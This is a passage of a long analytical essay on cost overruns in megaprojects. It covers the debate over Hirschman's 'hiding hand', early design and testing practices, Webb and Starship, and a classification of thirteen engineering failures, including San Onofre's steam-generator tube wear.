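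The average shortfall in benefits is a stronger objection. If a project's benefits are no higher than forecast but still cover its final cost, the forecast benefits would have covered that cost too, so planners who knew the true cost would have approved the project anyway. Underestimating the cost can therefore have saved a good project from rejection only if its benefits exceeded the forecast. In Flyvbjerg's data, benefits fell short of the forecast on average.

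Hirschman's argument could still hold. A planner who sees the obstacles but not their solutions will overestimate the cost, and may refuse a project that would have gone roughly to plan. Flyvbjerg could not test for this, because nobody recorded what planners would have thought had they known the obstacles, and overrun databases leave out good projects that planners refused. No one has counted these missed opportunities, which Hirschman called a less visible kind of disaster.

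Planners can avoid being too pessimistic without deceiving themselves about the difficulty. With reference class forecasting, they do not have to guess how inventive people will be, because the final costs of past projects already reflect the solutions their builders invented.

### The replies

The journal *World Development* published three replies to Flyvbjerg in 2018. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, objected to the method, arguing that Hirschman had described an unconscious habit of project managers and that large samples are the wrong tool for judging such an insight. Sunstein had once leaned the same way. In *Albert Hirschman's Hiding Hand* (2014), a draft foreword to a new edition of the book, he guessed that Hirschman would have claimed to describe a mechanism, not a testable hypothesis.

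Flyvbjerg answered that Hirschman made a claim about frequency when he wrote that people "typically" start projects this way. The book uses that word and the magazine essay uses "apt to", but both versions of the sentence explain why people start projects, not how often they succeed. On success, Hirschman wrote only that people attack the unexpected difficulties "and sometimes even succeed", and that they have to be rather lucky. Lepenies therefore has a point that Flyvbjerg refuted a stronger claim than Hirschman's most careful one, though Hirschman invited the stronger reading by suggesting that this might be "a general principle of action". The careful claim is of little use to planners, who need to know how likely people are to overcome the unexpected difficulties.

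Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, accepted that Hirschman had argued the case poorly but thought much of the approach was still valuable. Room and Ika both objected that Flyvbjerg had counted only direct costs and benefits. Flyvbjerg replied by citing the economist Roger Vickerman, who reviewed transport projects and found that wider benefits, where they exist, typically add 10–20%. Adding 20% to the benefits of the 327 projects would raise them from 89% of forecast to about 107%, still far below costs, which were 153% of forecast.

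That answer works less well outside transport, where the wider benefits may be of a different kind. More than half of the projects with cost data were roads, which rarely depend on a new invention. First-year use is also a poor guide for a new type of plant, whose output may climb for years. Flyvbjerg defends the measure by noting that projects that start below forecast usually stay below it. More than five years after it opened, the Channel Tunnel had only 45% of the passengers forecast for its opening year.

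*Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (Ika, 2018) offered rival data from 161 projects funded by the World Bank, and found Hirschman's hiding hand more common than the planning fallacy. Ika defined the hiding hand as a project that was badly managed but eventually succeeded, and the planning fallacy as one that was badly managed and failed. According to Flyvbjerg, only 3% of the projects fell in the planning fallacy group, and four times as many, or about 12%, in the hiding hand group. By those figures, most of the projects fitted neither definition.

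The data came from project supervisors, who each rated a project they remembered on a seven-point scale. Ika counted scores of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success. Flyvbjerg called this rigged, but the uneven split explains only a small part of the result. If supervisors had answered at random, about 24% of projects would have shown Hirschman's pattern and 18% the planning fallacy, a ratio of 1.3 to 1 instead of the observed 4 to 1. The more serious problem is that supervisors were judging projects they had worked on and had good reason to remember favorably.

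Kreiner (2020), in *Conflicting Notions of a Project*, traced the dispute to a narrow idea of what a project is, which keeps the field of project management from learning anything new from experience. This seems fair for San Lorenzo, an irrigation project that was late against its original plan but may have been a successful experiment in farming if judged by what Peru did next.

Ika, Pinto and Love (2022) tried to combine the two positions in *Moving Beyond the Planning Fallacy*, which proposed a principle of project behaviour that allows for both. *Exploring and Advancing the Fifth Hand Principle of Project Behavior* applied a version of it to a project at the Danish tax authority. A principle that allows for both outcomes will help planners only if they can use it to predict which one will occur. Flyvbjerg and Ika agree that the next step should be to find out when the hiding hand works.

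### A losing plant that teaches five others

Later builders can learn from a first-of-a-kind plant, and neither side's figures include this benefit. Suppose the jet-fuel plant again costs $1,800 million, and the fuel it makes over its life is worth $1,500 million after running costs. Its owner loses $300 million. But other companies study its problems, and ten years after the first plant began, five of them start similar plants that cost $1,350 million each.

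| | Pioneer | Each follower |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,800m | $1,350m |
| Value of fuel, after running costs | $1,500m | $1,500m |
| Profit or loss | −$300m | +$150m |

The five followers gain $750 million between them, but that money comes ten years later. At an interest rate of 6%, it is worth about $419 million to someone deciding today, which leaves a net gain of $119 million after the pioneer's loss. This result is fragile, because at 6% it takes at least four followers to cover the loss, and at 10% even five are not enough.

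If the pioneer's board had approved the plant on a budget of $1,000 million, it would have expected a profit of $500 million. The board would have refused if it had known the true cost, and nobody would have built any of the six plants. Hirschman seems to be right in this case, because the board's mistake left the world better off.

However, a payment to the pioneer could get the project approved without the board being mistaken. The board refuses the honest plan because the benefits go to other companies. A government that expected five followers could offer the pioneer a $300 million grant. Alternatively, each follower could pay a fee of about $107 million when it starts its own project, which would cover the pioneer's loss with interest and still leave the follower $43 million better off.

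Such payments are hard to arrange. Every company would rather wait for someone else to go first, and much of what a first plant teaches, such as how wet wood chips behave in a hopper, is difficult to patent and easy for competitors to learn by hiring a few of its engineers. A government can provide the money, but it has to guess how many followers will come, and the promoters of a losing plant have good reason to promise many. Costs in the American nuclear industry rose as companies built more reactors, and France has not built another breeder since Superphénix. If the jet-fuel followers' costs had fallen only to $1,500 million, they would have gained nothing, and the grant would have paid for knowledge with no commercial value.

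These problems are reasons to examine the promises closely, but deceiving the first project's owner solves none of them. The number of later projects remains just as uncertain, and the loss falls on people who never agreed to it. The loss can also discourage later projects, as the gap in American reactor construction after Vogtle suggests.

An informed sponsor can also get the lessons for less money. If a $200 million demonstration plant with commercial-size equipment would teach followers as much as the full plant, it would make sense to build that and avoid the $300 million loss. A sponsor that does build the full plant can fit extra instruments and agree beforehand to share the data. A board that expects an ordinary profit has no reason to do any of this. Hirschman similarly recommended that projects whose troubles show up early should grow gradually, like pilot projects.

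Optimism can also prevent the learning that might have justified it, because companies that expect no trouble do not wait for the first plant to finish. The three Australian nickel plants started up within months of one another, so none could learn much from the others' start-ups. Utilities began building all eight AP1000 reactors before any had run. If all six jet-fuel companies had believed the $1,000 million estimate and started together, each would have lost $300 million, a total of $1,800 million for lessons they could have learned from one plant for $300 million.

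## What do projects that finish close to plan do differently?

About a third of very large industrial projects succeed, even by generous criteria, according to Edward Merrow, who led RAND's study of pioneer plants and later founded the consultancy Independent Project Analysis. In the firm's *Weak Project Systems Imperil Next Generation Nuclear Projects* (2021), Merrow puts the share for nuclear projects at about a tenth. Successful projects mostly rely on methods that engineers have known for decades, nearly all of which require money or time early on.

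### Design first, then build

Front-end loading is the industry's name for finishing the design, site work and planning before the owner commits to building. It resembles what RAND called project definition, the largest factor in its cost equation. The owner's staff study the site and the rules that apply there, and engineers take the design far enough that detailed drawing can start right after approval. The owner also plans the whole construction job, because each contractor plans only its own part.

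Avoiding late changes helps projects finish close to plan because changes get more expensive as a project goes on, as EDF found at Flamanville. Independent Project Analysis found that major late changes add 12% to a project's cost on average.

*The Path to Better Site and Sustaining Capital Projects* (Marton, 2025) draws on one firm's records of more than 4,500 projects, mostly upkeep and improvements at existing plants. Projects with a good rating for early definition spent 8–9% of their total cost on it, about three percentage points more than poorly defined ones, and cost about 15% less for what they built. On a $1 billion plant, that would mean spending an extra $30 million early to save $150 million. Only 13% of the projects in the past five years started with a good rating.

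Independent Project Analysis sells advice on front-end loading, and outsiders can't check its private database, but there is some support from other sources. In *Front End Engineering Design (FEED) for Large Industrial Projects*, Yussef, Gibson and El Asmar studied 33 finished projects worth $8.83 billion and found that those with mature early engineering did 20% better on cost growth. The Construction Industry Institute's *Assessing the Maturity and Accuracy of Front End Engineering Design* (2018) reports a 24% gap in cost performance when the engineering was also accurate. The two publications probably describe the same research, so they count as one check.

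That check covers only cost growth, the difference between the estimated and final cost. Marton's 15% is a claim that the same plant costs less to build, and only the firm's own data support it. As with GAO's weapons programmes, some of the gap probably comes from better managers and easier projects.

An owner pays for early work before knowing whether the project will go ahead, and loses that money if it doesn't. The work also takes time. Independent Project Analysis (2025) reports that the period from scoping to the final investment decision has grown by 15% in recent projects, although it attributes the increase to staffing problems rather than more thorough work.

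### Scaling up in steps

Engineers can't get missing measurements from drawings. Suppose a chemical reaction gives off heat that escapes through the vessel wall. A vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times as much wall, so each litre has a tenth of the cooling surface. A mixture that stays cool in the laboratory may therefore overheat in the factory. Engineers who first build one or two sizes in between can measure how the temperature changes and add cooling before they order the big vessel.

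Companies are often in too much of a hurry to wait for pilot plant results. *Mini-plant Demonstration Integrated with Process Development and Final Commercial Design* (2015) calls very small pilot plants a key step but describes running them during the design of the full plant. This shortens development, but the designers have to choose some equipment before the measurements arrive, and redo the work if they guessed wrong.

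Owners can also limit the number of new steps in one plant. If each new step has an independent 80% chance of working properly at first, a plant with four new steps has a 41% chance that all of them will. With only one new step, operators also know where to look when something goes wrong. *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects* (Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden, 1988), a RAND study of 52 projects costing $500 million or more, advised sponsors to ask whether new technology was essential to the project's purpose.

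Careful preparation can produce very quick starts. McNulty (2014), in *Plant Ramp-Up Profiles an Update with Emphasis on Process Development*, added the fast Series 1A curve to show that owners who are certain they have prepared thoroughly should not be too pessimistic about early income. But McNulty picked the plants behind the curve for their results, so an owner can't use it to estimate the chance of such a start.

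A slow start is expensive. For a hypothetical gold plant costing $397 million, ramping up along the Series 2 curve instead of Series 1 would wipe out almost half of the project's net present value (its future profit discounted to today). Owners can reduce the risk by setting aside money for modifications after start-up and by planning for a workforce that is often three times its normal size during the ramp-up. Many instead expect to pay for this from the plant's earnings.

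Testing delays the income from the full plant. Suppose the jet-fuel plant would cost $1,800 million and produce fuel worth $2,200 million, a profit of $400 million. A $200 million demonstration plant would delay the full plant by three years, and at 6% interest a dollar of profit received three years later is worth 84 cents. The demonstration pays for itself only if it cuts the cost of the full plant by about $315 million (18%) or adds as much to the value of its output. RAND's figures for pioneer plants suggest that this is possible, but an owner with a fairly familiar process might reasonably skip the demonstration.

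### Building the same thing again

China's second series of AP1000s reached its early milestones in about half the time the first took, and crews at Hinkley Point C performed 20–30% better on the second unit. Such gains depend on keeping the same design, suppliers and workers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020) therefore urged governments to commit to the next set of reactors before the industry lost the skills it had rebuilt on the last ones.

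A standard design also makes it safer to commit early. Independent Project Analysis (2022) notes that some teams have to promise a cost and schedule when they are only a third to a half of the way through choosing the project's scope. The added risk depends greatly on how much of the scope is already standard.

Repeating a design means the owner has to refuse even good improvements, because each change gives the crews something new to learn. Every copy also shares any fault in the design. In late 2021 EDF found stress corrosion cracks in safety pipes at one of its N4 reactors. It then had to inspect and repair others, and in 2022 France's nuclear output fell to its lowest level in more than 30 years.

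### Many small units

Solar farms take repetition furthest. A 500-megawatt farm has about a million panels, so its builders have usually had far more practice by the end of the first week than a reactor crew gets in a career. A manufacturer can test a panel to destruction for a few hundred dollars. The farm can sell electricity from the finished rows while workers install the rest, and a broken panel does not stop the others. These advantages probably explain much of why solar and wind farms overrun so much less than nuclear stations.

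Random errors also tend to cancel out. If the cost of each unit varies by 50% either way, independently of the others, the average cost of 100 units varies by only about 5%. Errors that affect many units at once don't cancel out. In 2023, for example, the manufacturer Siemens Gamesa found faults in the blades and bearings of its newer onshore wind turbines, and its parent company expected repairs to cost €1.6 billion.

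Small units lose economies of scale. By an old rule of thumb in chemical engineering, a plant's cost rises with the 0.6 power of its capacity, so a plant one-tenth the size costs about a quarter as much, and ten of them cost about 2.5 times as much as one big plant. Builders have to make up that difference by lowering costs as they repeat the work.

| Fall in cost with each doubling of units built | Units needed before a small one matches the big plant per unit of output |
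|---|---|
| 20% (roughly the record of solar panels) | 18 |
| 10% | About 430 |
| 6% (a common assumption for advanced reactors) | About 30,000 |

The table assumes that the big plant gets no cheaper and that the small ones save money only through practice, though they would also save interest by opening sooner. It still shows why splitting works for solar panels, which factories make by the million, and is much less certain to work for reactors. The American company NuScale planned a station of six small reactors in Idaho, but the cost estimate rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and the customers cancelled it in 2023 before construction began. Some projects, such as tunnels, can't be split because they are useless until they are finished.

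### Outside review of estimates

Since 2000, Norway's finance ministry has hired outside consultants to check the estimates for large public projects before Parliament votes on them. The consultants work out a range of possible costs. Parliament normally sets the ceiling at the amount with an 85% chance of being enough. The agency running the project gets a target closer to the amount with a 50% chance, and needs permission to spend more. This lets the state budget for problems without giving managers a reserve they would probably spend.

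Norwegian researchers found that roughly four in five of the reviewed projects finished within the ceiling, close to the promised 85%. Most were roads, railways and public buildings, so the result is weak evidence about new technology. The check also came late in the process. Estimates for Norwegian roads often rose a lot between the first proposal and the vote, by which time local politicians were attached to the project. In 2005 Norway added a review earlier in the process to assess whether the project is the right solution.

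Besides adding uplifts to transport estimates, Britain has sent independent reviewers to examine government projects at key decisions since 2001. For years before main construction of the HS2 railway began in 2020, the reviewers rated its successful delivery as in doubt. Ministers went ahead, and in 2023 the rating fell to the lowest on the scale. The Norwegian consultants have more influence because their figures go into the budget that Norway's parliament approves, whereas British ministers could accept the warning without changing the plan.

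### One chance or many attempts

Some machines are too new for any of this to give much assurance, so their builders have to find the faults by testing. The James Webb Space Telescope and SpaceX's Starship rocket are extreme examples of two ways to test.

Webb works 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no repair crew can reach it. It had to fold up to fit inside its rocket and then unfold in space, and NASA counted 344 places where a single failure could end the mission. Engineers therefore tested as much as they could on the ground, and kept the telescope's mirrors and instruments in a cold vacuum chamber in Houston for about 100 days of testing.

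NASA's early plans in the late 1990s put the cost of the James Webb Space Telescope at between $500 million and $1 billion, with a launch around 2007. The formal baseline, set in 2009, was $5.0 billion and a launch in June 2014. Webb launched on 25 December 2021, seven and a half years later than the 2009 plan, and cost about $9.7 billion, about 95% over that baseline in current prices. Some of the overrun and delay was avoidable. Workers cleaned valves with the wrong solvent, and a vibration test in 2018 shook loose fasteners that a technician had not tightened enough. An independent review estimated that human errors had added about $600 million and 18 months.

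But the James Webb telescope worked. It unfolded without a serious fault in about two weeks, its images are sharper than NASA had required, and it has fuel for more than 20 years instead of the planned ten. By contrast, NASA launched the Hubble telescope in 1990 with a mirror ground to the wrong shape, because it had skipped a test of the whole optical system. Astronauts fitted corrective optics in 1993, which they could do only because the Space Shuttle could reach Hubble.

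SpaceX began flying cheap steel prototypes of Starship's upper stage in 2019. In 2020 and 2021 it lost four in high-altitude tests before one landed intact. Since 2023 it has flown the upper stage on top of the first-stage booster.

| Flights | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2023 | SpaceX lost both; the first also wrecked the launch pad |
| 3–6 | 2024 | All four reached their planned path; on the fifth, the launch tower caught the returning booster |
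| 7–9 | January–May 2025 | SpaceX lost all three ships, the first of a redesigned version |
| 10–11 | August and October 2025 | Both succeeded |
| 12–13 | May and July 2026 | Both launches of a third version succeeded, but the boosters hit the sea at high speed |
| 14 | 28 September 2026 | First flight to reach orbit, with 26 working satellites |
| 15 | 13–14 November 2026 | Second orbital flight; the tower caught the ship for the first time |

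By the usual count, ten of Starship's 15 flights succeeded and five failed. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that the latest flight was meant to catch both stages, but the booster had to divert and came down in the Gulf of Mexico. The ship returned after 22.5 hours, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). The three losses in early 2025 came after four good flights and a redesign, which fits the earlier evidence that changing a design brings back some of the risks of a first build.

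Failing often did not keep Starship on schedule. On 28 September 2019 SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, said that it might reach orbit within six months, but it took seven years. In November 2024 a SpaceX manager hoped to catch a ship within about six months and to launch as many as 25 times in 2025. Starship launched five times that year, and the catch took two years. It has not yet refuelled in orbit or landed on the Moon, and NASA is counting on it to do both. But the company's older rocket, the Falcon 9, whose early boosters crashed repeatedly while SpaceX was learning to land them, has now had 718 full successes in 721 launches.

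Breaking prototypes makes sense when each one is cheap compared with the final programme, the builder can make another in weeks or months, and a failure does little harm to other people. Even Starship only partly meets the last condition, because debris from its seventh flight fell near the Turks and Caicos Islands and airliners had to divert. A reactor builder can test pumps, valves and fuel rods until they break, but not a fuelled reactor.

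Testing everything beforehand makes sense when the builder can reproduce the working conditions on the ground, and either there will be only one machine or a failure would be intolerable. Builders can't reproduce those conditions for problems that take years to appear, such as the slow wear on the fuel grids at Taishan. Most builders use some of both approaches. SpaceX fires its engines on test stands before every flight, and NASA's engineers built and tested trial versions of Webb's parts for years before they assembled the telescope.

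### Why firms skip the work

Most large companies know these methods, and many have written them into their own rules. Munshi, writing in the same newsletter as Marton, reports on a recent sample of large projects from companies with some of the strongest project systems in industry. Only 16% of the projects had the best level of definition at approval, and only 45% had appointed a construction manager of their own by then. Their average delay had roughly doubled in 20 years, to about 18%.

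Marton found that companies often have the right procedure but let projects proceed without following it. They are short of staff, one person fills several roles, and the managers who are supposed to stop unready projects don't. Teams also tend to find reasons to use the shorter procedure for simple projects on complicated ones.

Executives can see steel going up, but early design work gives them documents and a higher cost estimate. Independent Project Analysis reports that executives tend to stick to the first estimate they hear and are reluctant to pay for the work that would correct it. They also want to reach the market first. The firm's *Closing the Operational Performance Gap* found that, among plants that ran below 80% of capacity in their first year for business reasons, about half had misjudged the market. The firm attributes many of these failures to schedule pressure and to weak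 business cases that more early work might have exposed.

Hurrying can still be the right decision. If a product will sell at twice its usual price for two years, the extra income may be worth more than a 20% overrun. The owners of Murrin Murrin and Cawse made that bet on nickel, but a rushed plant may not be working while prices are high.

Merrow thinks most American and European utilities never form a team that knows how to run a very large project, because they build at most one a decade. For years they also left the job to contractors working for a fixed price. Merrow proposes naming one utility in each American region as its nuclear builder and promising it several reactors over a long period. Otherwise, no company would have a reason to pay for a permanent team of specialists between projects.

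## Which failures come from thinking, which from institutions and which from physics?

Most large companies know how to avoid many overruns but don't do the necessary work, which suggests that institutions cause much of the trouble. But no neglected procedure explains the power drops at the Phénix reactor. Researchers disagree about how much each kind of cause matters, partly because they have studied different projects.

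### The rival explanations

Flyvbjerg blames optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation, though his emphasis has shifted. In their 2002 paper on transport projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues rejected optimism as a main cause, because a whole profession would not go on making the same honest mistake for 70 years. They concluded that promoters lie to get projects started. In a later interview, Construction Briefing's *Megaprojects*, Flyvbjerg names both "psychology" and "power" as root causes. On this view, optimism is to blame even when a tunnel hits unexpected rock, since tunnellers have met bad ground many times and could have looked up how often.

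Peter Love, one of the critics who called Flyvbjerg's choice between delusion and deception a false one, looks at what happens during the work. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (Locatelli, 2018) summarises his view that a project's scope changes as it develops and that faults stay hidden until something exposes them. Love also objects that researchers test one cause at a time. Locatelli compares this to asking why a fashion model in high heels fell over on a rainy night. Studying only the heels or only the rain could miss that the combination caused the fall. Similarly, nuclear projects may overrun because their designs are seldom standardised, not because they are nuclear.

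Engineers attribute these failures to technical surprise. Their best evidence is a RAND study of pioneer plants, which found that those using more new technology overran more and produced less. Edward Merrow, who led the study, now puts most of the blame on other causes. His list of the seven main mistakes in very large projects, which Locatelli reproduces, starts with greed and schedule pressure and does not include technical surprise.

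These accounts are partly about different questions. Flyvbjerg explains why the budget was too low, Love explains how the extra cost built up, and the engineers explain why some plants did not work. All three could be true of the same plant. For example, a weld could crack for physical reasons in a plant whose optimistic budget included no money for repairs.

### Would honest mistakes lean one way?

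The 2002 paper's case that forecasters lied rests mainly on statistics. Honest forecasters, the argument goes, would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them, and would improve with practice. But most of the projects cost more than estimated, and among the 111 with a known decision year, estimates did not improve between 1910 and 1998.

Even honest errors can lead to a bias toward overruns when a funder chooses the lowest estimate. Suppose three cities each propose a railway that would actually cost $100 million. Their engineers make honest estimates, as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of $25 million. If the government funds the railway with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be too low seven times out of eight. It will average about $79 million, and a railway budgeted at that amount would overrun by 27%. Locatelli calls this the winner's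 curse, a term from the study of auctions.

The invented numbers come very close to the real ones, 86% and 28%, and the example assumes no dishonesty. It shows only that selection could produce the pattern, since governments rarely choose between identical projects on price alone. But selection would also explain why roads overran less than railways, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues took as a hint of deception. They suggested that American states have less need to make road projects look cheap because they receive much of their road money by formula. Projects don't compete for money given out by formula, so there is also no winner's curse.

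Omissions also tend to make estimates too low. An estimator adds up the parts of a plan, and it is much easier to forget a pipe the plant needs than to include one it doesn't.

Costs are also lopsided, because a project can cost three times its budget but can't cost less than nothing. An estimator who honestly reports the most likely cost will therefore give a figure below the average. This effect alone is too weak to explain the data. If costs followed a lognormal distribution, a standard model for lopsided quantities, and such estimates led to an average overrun of 28%, they would be too low in about 66% of projects, compared with the observed 86%.

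The lack of improvement is weak evidence too. A forecaster may wait ten years to learn how a project turned out, and by then someone else is estimating the next one. A government that does not correct for the winner's curse will also suffer from it in every contest it holds.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that planners could have allowed for all of this by using the records of other projects, as reference class forecasting does. That is a good reply, but it changes the accusation from lying to poor reasoning.

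The statistics show that the estimates were biased, but not that anyone intended it. Interviews provide better evidence of lying. The planning researcher Martin Wachs talked to officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American public transport, and many said they had to "cook" their forecasts. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger forecasts to satisfy a local politician. Wachs acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial, and the 2002 paper did not claim final proof that lying was the main cause.

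### Three questions, in order

Large samples can't separate these causes, but the history of a single failure sometimes can. The method is to find the fact that the builders did not know or did not act on, and then to ask:

1. Did someone know it, or could the project have found it out cheaply by asking, looking it up or running a test? If so, the cause is institutional.
2. If not, did the information that the builders already had imply it? If so, the cause is cognitive, because a better reasoner would have seen it.
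3. If not, what test would have shown it, and how long would that have taken? The cause is physical, and the answer measures how much building or waiting the knowledge would have cost.

A reasonable limit for "cheaply" is a check that costs less than 1% of the project's budget and takes less than six months. The order of the questions also affects the result. If an engineer warned the managers and they ignored the warning, the cause is institutional, even if a clever outsider could have worked it out. Forecasts normally belong under the second question, because nobody can look up the final cost of a plant that doesn't exist yet. If a failure depended on two facts and the questions give different answers for them, its cause is mixed.

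### San Onofre's steam generators

The San Onofre nuclear station in California is a good test of the method because the regulator and the manufacturer both published detailed investigations. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin U-shaped tubes and boils the water around them. In 2004 the station's owner, Southern California Edison, ordered four replacement steam generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, two for each of its working reactors, Units 2 and 3.

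On 31 January 2012, after about 11 months of operation, a tube in Unit 3 leaked. The radiation dose to the public was about 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100. But eight tubes then failed pressure tests, according to the NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), and about 160 tubes in each of the unit's two steam generators had worn against neighbouring tubes. Edison announced in June 2013 that it would permanently close both reactors.

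Tubes in a fast stream of steam and water can set one another shaking. When one moves, it changes the flow around the next. At low speeds the motion dies away, but above a critical speed the flow adds energy faster than damping removes it, and the swings grow rapidly. Engineers call this fluid-elastic instability and estimate its onset with Connors' equation:

critical speed = K × f × D × √(m × δ ÷ (ρ × D²))

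K is a constant from experiments, f is the tube's natural frequency, D its diameter, m its mass per metre, δ a measure of damping, and ρ the density of the fluid around it. The stability ratio is the actual speed divided by the critical speed, and it must stay below 1. Extra supports help by shortening the free length of tube, which raises f.

A U-shaped tube can swing sideways, out of the plane of its bend, or back and forth within that plane. Mitsubishi put flat bars between the columns of tubes to stop the sideways motion, supporting each bend at up to 12 points. The tubes in Unit 3 moved within the plane instead, sliding along the bars until they hit one another.

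The designers had been wrong about two things, the speed of the flow and the grip of the bars.

For one tube that both the NRC and Mitsubishi analysed, the design code, FIT-III, had given a peak speed of 2.5 metres per second. Another code, ATHOS, gave 5.2 when the NRC ran it and 5.6 when Mitsubishi did. The largest stability ratio in the design calculations was 0.5, and doubling the speed would roughly double the ratio.

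Mitsubishi could easily have found this out by running both codes on the new design, since it had already compared them with experimental data in 2002. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Root Cause Analysis Report for tube wear* traces part of the error to a wrong definition of the gap between tubes. NRC inspectors who visited the company found that nobody had properly checked the figures passing from the flow code to the vibration code, because neither of the two departments involved had taken on the task. Edison had noticed weak design control at Mitsubishi in its first audits and kept the company under extra supervision until May 2006. The wrong definition was an error of thought, but an ordinary check would have caught it, so the cause is institutional. The NRC (2013) judged the problem at Unit 3 to be of low to moderate safety significance and cited Edison for failing to verify the design.

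The grip of the bars is a harder case. In a supplementary report, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries acknowledges that in February 2005, eight months before its team settled the design, researchers published a laboratory experiment in which U-shaped tubes became unstable within their plane. But that rig was small and had a single bar. In a 1983 experiment, tubes had stayed stable in that direction even at three times the flow speed expected to make them unstable. A 2002 Japanese engineering guideline advised designers to ignore in-plane motion if they had controlled sideways motion, and a standard textbook said nobody had observed in-plane instability. Researchers had seen the effect, but it would be a stretch to say that anyone knew the generators were at risk.

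A bar blocks a tube's sideways motion by being in the way, but it resists in-plane motion only by friction, which requires the bar to press on the tube. Edison and Mitsubishi had asked for bars with an "effective zero" gap and no excessive pressure. Unit 3's parts were made more precisely than Unit 2's, and Mitsubishi later calculated that its bars pressed on the tubes about half as hard as Unit 2's. Unit 2 had only two tubes with this kind of wear after running for about twice as long. More precise manufacturing seems to have made the problem worse, although the NRC's inspectors also wondered whether a repair, during which the factory had turned each Unit 3 generator about 300 extra times, had contributed.

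A very careful reasoner might have noticed that perfect bars would not grip the tubes, and worried about it. But they could not have predicted the failure, because the force needed depends on how much steam surrounds the tubes, which nobody had measured. In *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, three NRC managers, Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), describe the event as the first known case of in-plane instability in any steam generator. They wrote that design tools still did not fully cover the effect, and that proper guidance might take extensive laboratory testing.

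This cause is physical. A mock-up of the actual bundle of tubes and bars, tested in a flow of steam and water, would have shown it, but Mitsubishi did not build one for this design. A mock-up would probably have taken longer than six months, and it would have needed bars as precise as Unit 3's. Running one reactor first and inspecting it would not have been enough, because Unit 2 would have looked nearly healthy.

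Licensing rules also shaped the design. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a reactor's owner can make some changes without the NRC's prior approval, and the NRC Inspector General reports that Edison replaced the generators this way. Edison therefore asked for new generators as close as possible to the old ones in "form, fit, and function". But it also wanted a more corrosion-resistant tube alloy, which conducts about 10% less heat, so Mitsubishi had to fit 9,727 tubes where there had been 9,350. This made the bundle tighter, with more steam in it.

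The design team saw in 2005 that there would be a lot of steam and considered changes to reduce it. Mitsubishi's two reports give different reasons why the team rejected them. The root cause report mentions, among other difficulties, that the changes might have made it harder to use the licensing rule. The supplementary report says only that none of them would have reduced the steam enough to be worthwhile. According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), the environmental group Friends of the Earth said that Edison "clearly knew about design problems", and Edison denied rejecting changes simply to avoid a licence amendment.

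Dapas and colleagues call the licensing issues "tangential" to the technical cause. The NRC had an interest in defending its own conduct, but they are probably right. The new generators had to fit into the old space whatever the licensing rules were. A full review might have caught the wrong flow speed, but the NRC's guidance on vibrating tubes was vague at the time, and its reviewers had no more reason than Mitsubishi to look for in-plane motion.

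Mitsubishi says the correct speed would not have saved the generators. Using ATHOS's figures and assuming every bar worked, it calculated a stability ratio below 0.75 for the sideways motion, which is within normal practice, and it says it might at most have added another bar. An extra bar would not have helped if it did not press on the tubes. But Mitsubishi had a strong interest in calling the failure unforeseeable, and a design team that had found twice the expected speed might have started to question its other assumptions. San Onofre is best classed as partly institutional and partly physical.

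### Thirteen failures

The table applies the same questions to San Onofre and to 12 failures from earlier sections. The main reading uses the limits of 1% of the budget and six months for a test. On the stricter reading, a fact was within reach only if someone at the project, its suppliers or its regulator already had it, or if a test that was normal at the time would have shown it. On the looser reading, a fact was also within reach if it had been published anywhere, or if a test costing up to 10% of the budget and taking up to two years would have shown it.

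| Failure | Reasoning | Main reading | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamanville's 54-month schedule | EDF's own N4 reactors had taken far longer | Cognitive | Cognitive | Cognitive |
| Kemper County's budget | RAND had published the poor record of new plants that handle solids | Cognitive | Cognitive | Cognitive |
| Flamanville's early start | Managers knew that most of the detailed design was missing | Institutional | Institutional | Institutional |
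| Hubble's mirror | NASA skipped a test of the whole optical system | Institutional | Institutional | Institutional |
| Air in Superphénix's argon | Phénix and PFR had instruments to detect it, but Superphénix did not | Institutional | Institutional | Institutional |
| Monju's thermometer tube | A cheap test in water would probably have shown the vibration | Institutional | Physical | Institutional |
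| Australian nickel plants | Owners in a hurry ordered equipment that nobody had run at that size | Mixed | Physical | Institutional |
| PFR's leaking welds | Hard, stressed welds were an obvious weak point, but only service showed how one leak started others | Mixed | Mixed | Institutional |
| San Onofre's tubes | Nobody checked the flow speed, and nobody had seen the vibration in service | Mixed | Mixed | Institutional |
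| Kemper County's gas coolers | Only months of running showed how soon they would need replacing | Physical | Physical | Institutional |
| Taishan's fuel grids | The wear appeared in operation, and its cause is still uncertain | Physical | Physical | Physical |
| Swelling steel at PFR | Researchers first saw it two years after the design, in steel from a working reactor | Physical | Physical | Physical |
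| Phénix's power drops | A long investigation never found the cause | Physical | Physical | Physical |

The totals are:

| Cause | Main reading | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Cognitive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Physical | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Mixed | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Physical facts mattered in seven of the 13 failures on the main reading, eight on the stricter one and three on the looser one, counting the mixed cases, which all have a physical part. In the five cases that change label most easily, including Monju's thermometer tube and Kemper's coolers, a test on less than the full plant might have revealed the problem. How many failures count as physical therefore depends largely on how much testing it is reasonable to expect.

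The small number of cognitive cases is misleading. Nearly every project in the table also had an overly optimistic budget or schedule, but only two rows are about forecasts. The count also depends on the order of the questions, since Mitsubishi's wrong gap would be classed as cognitive if the question about reasoning came first.

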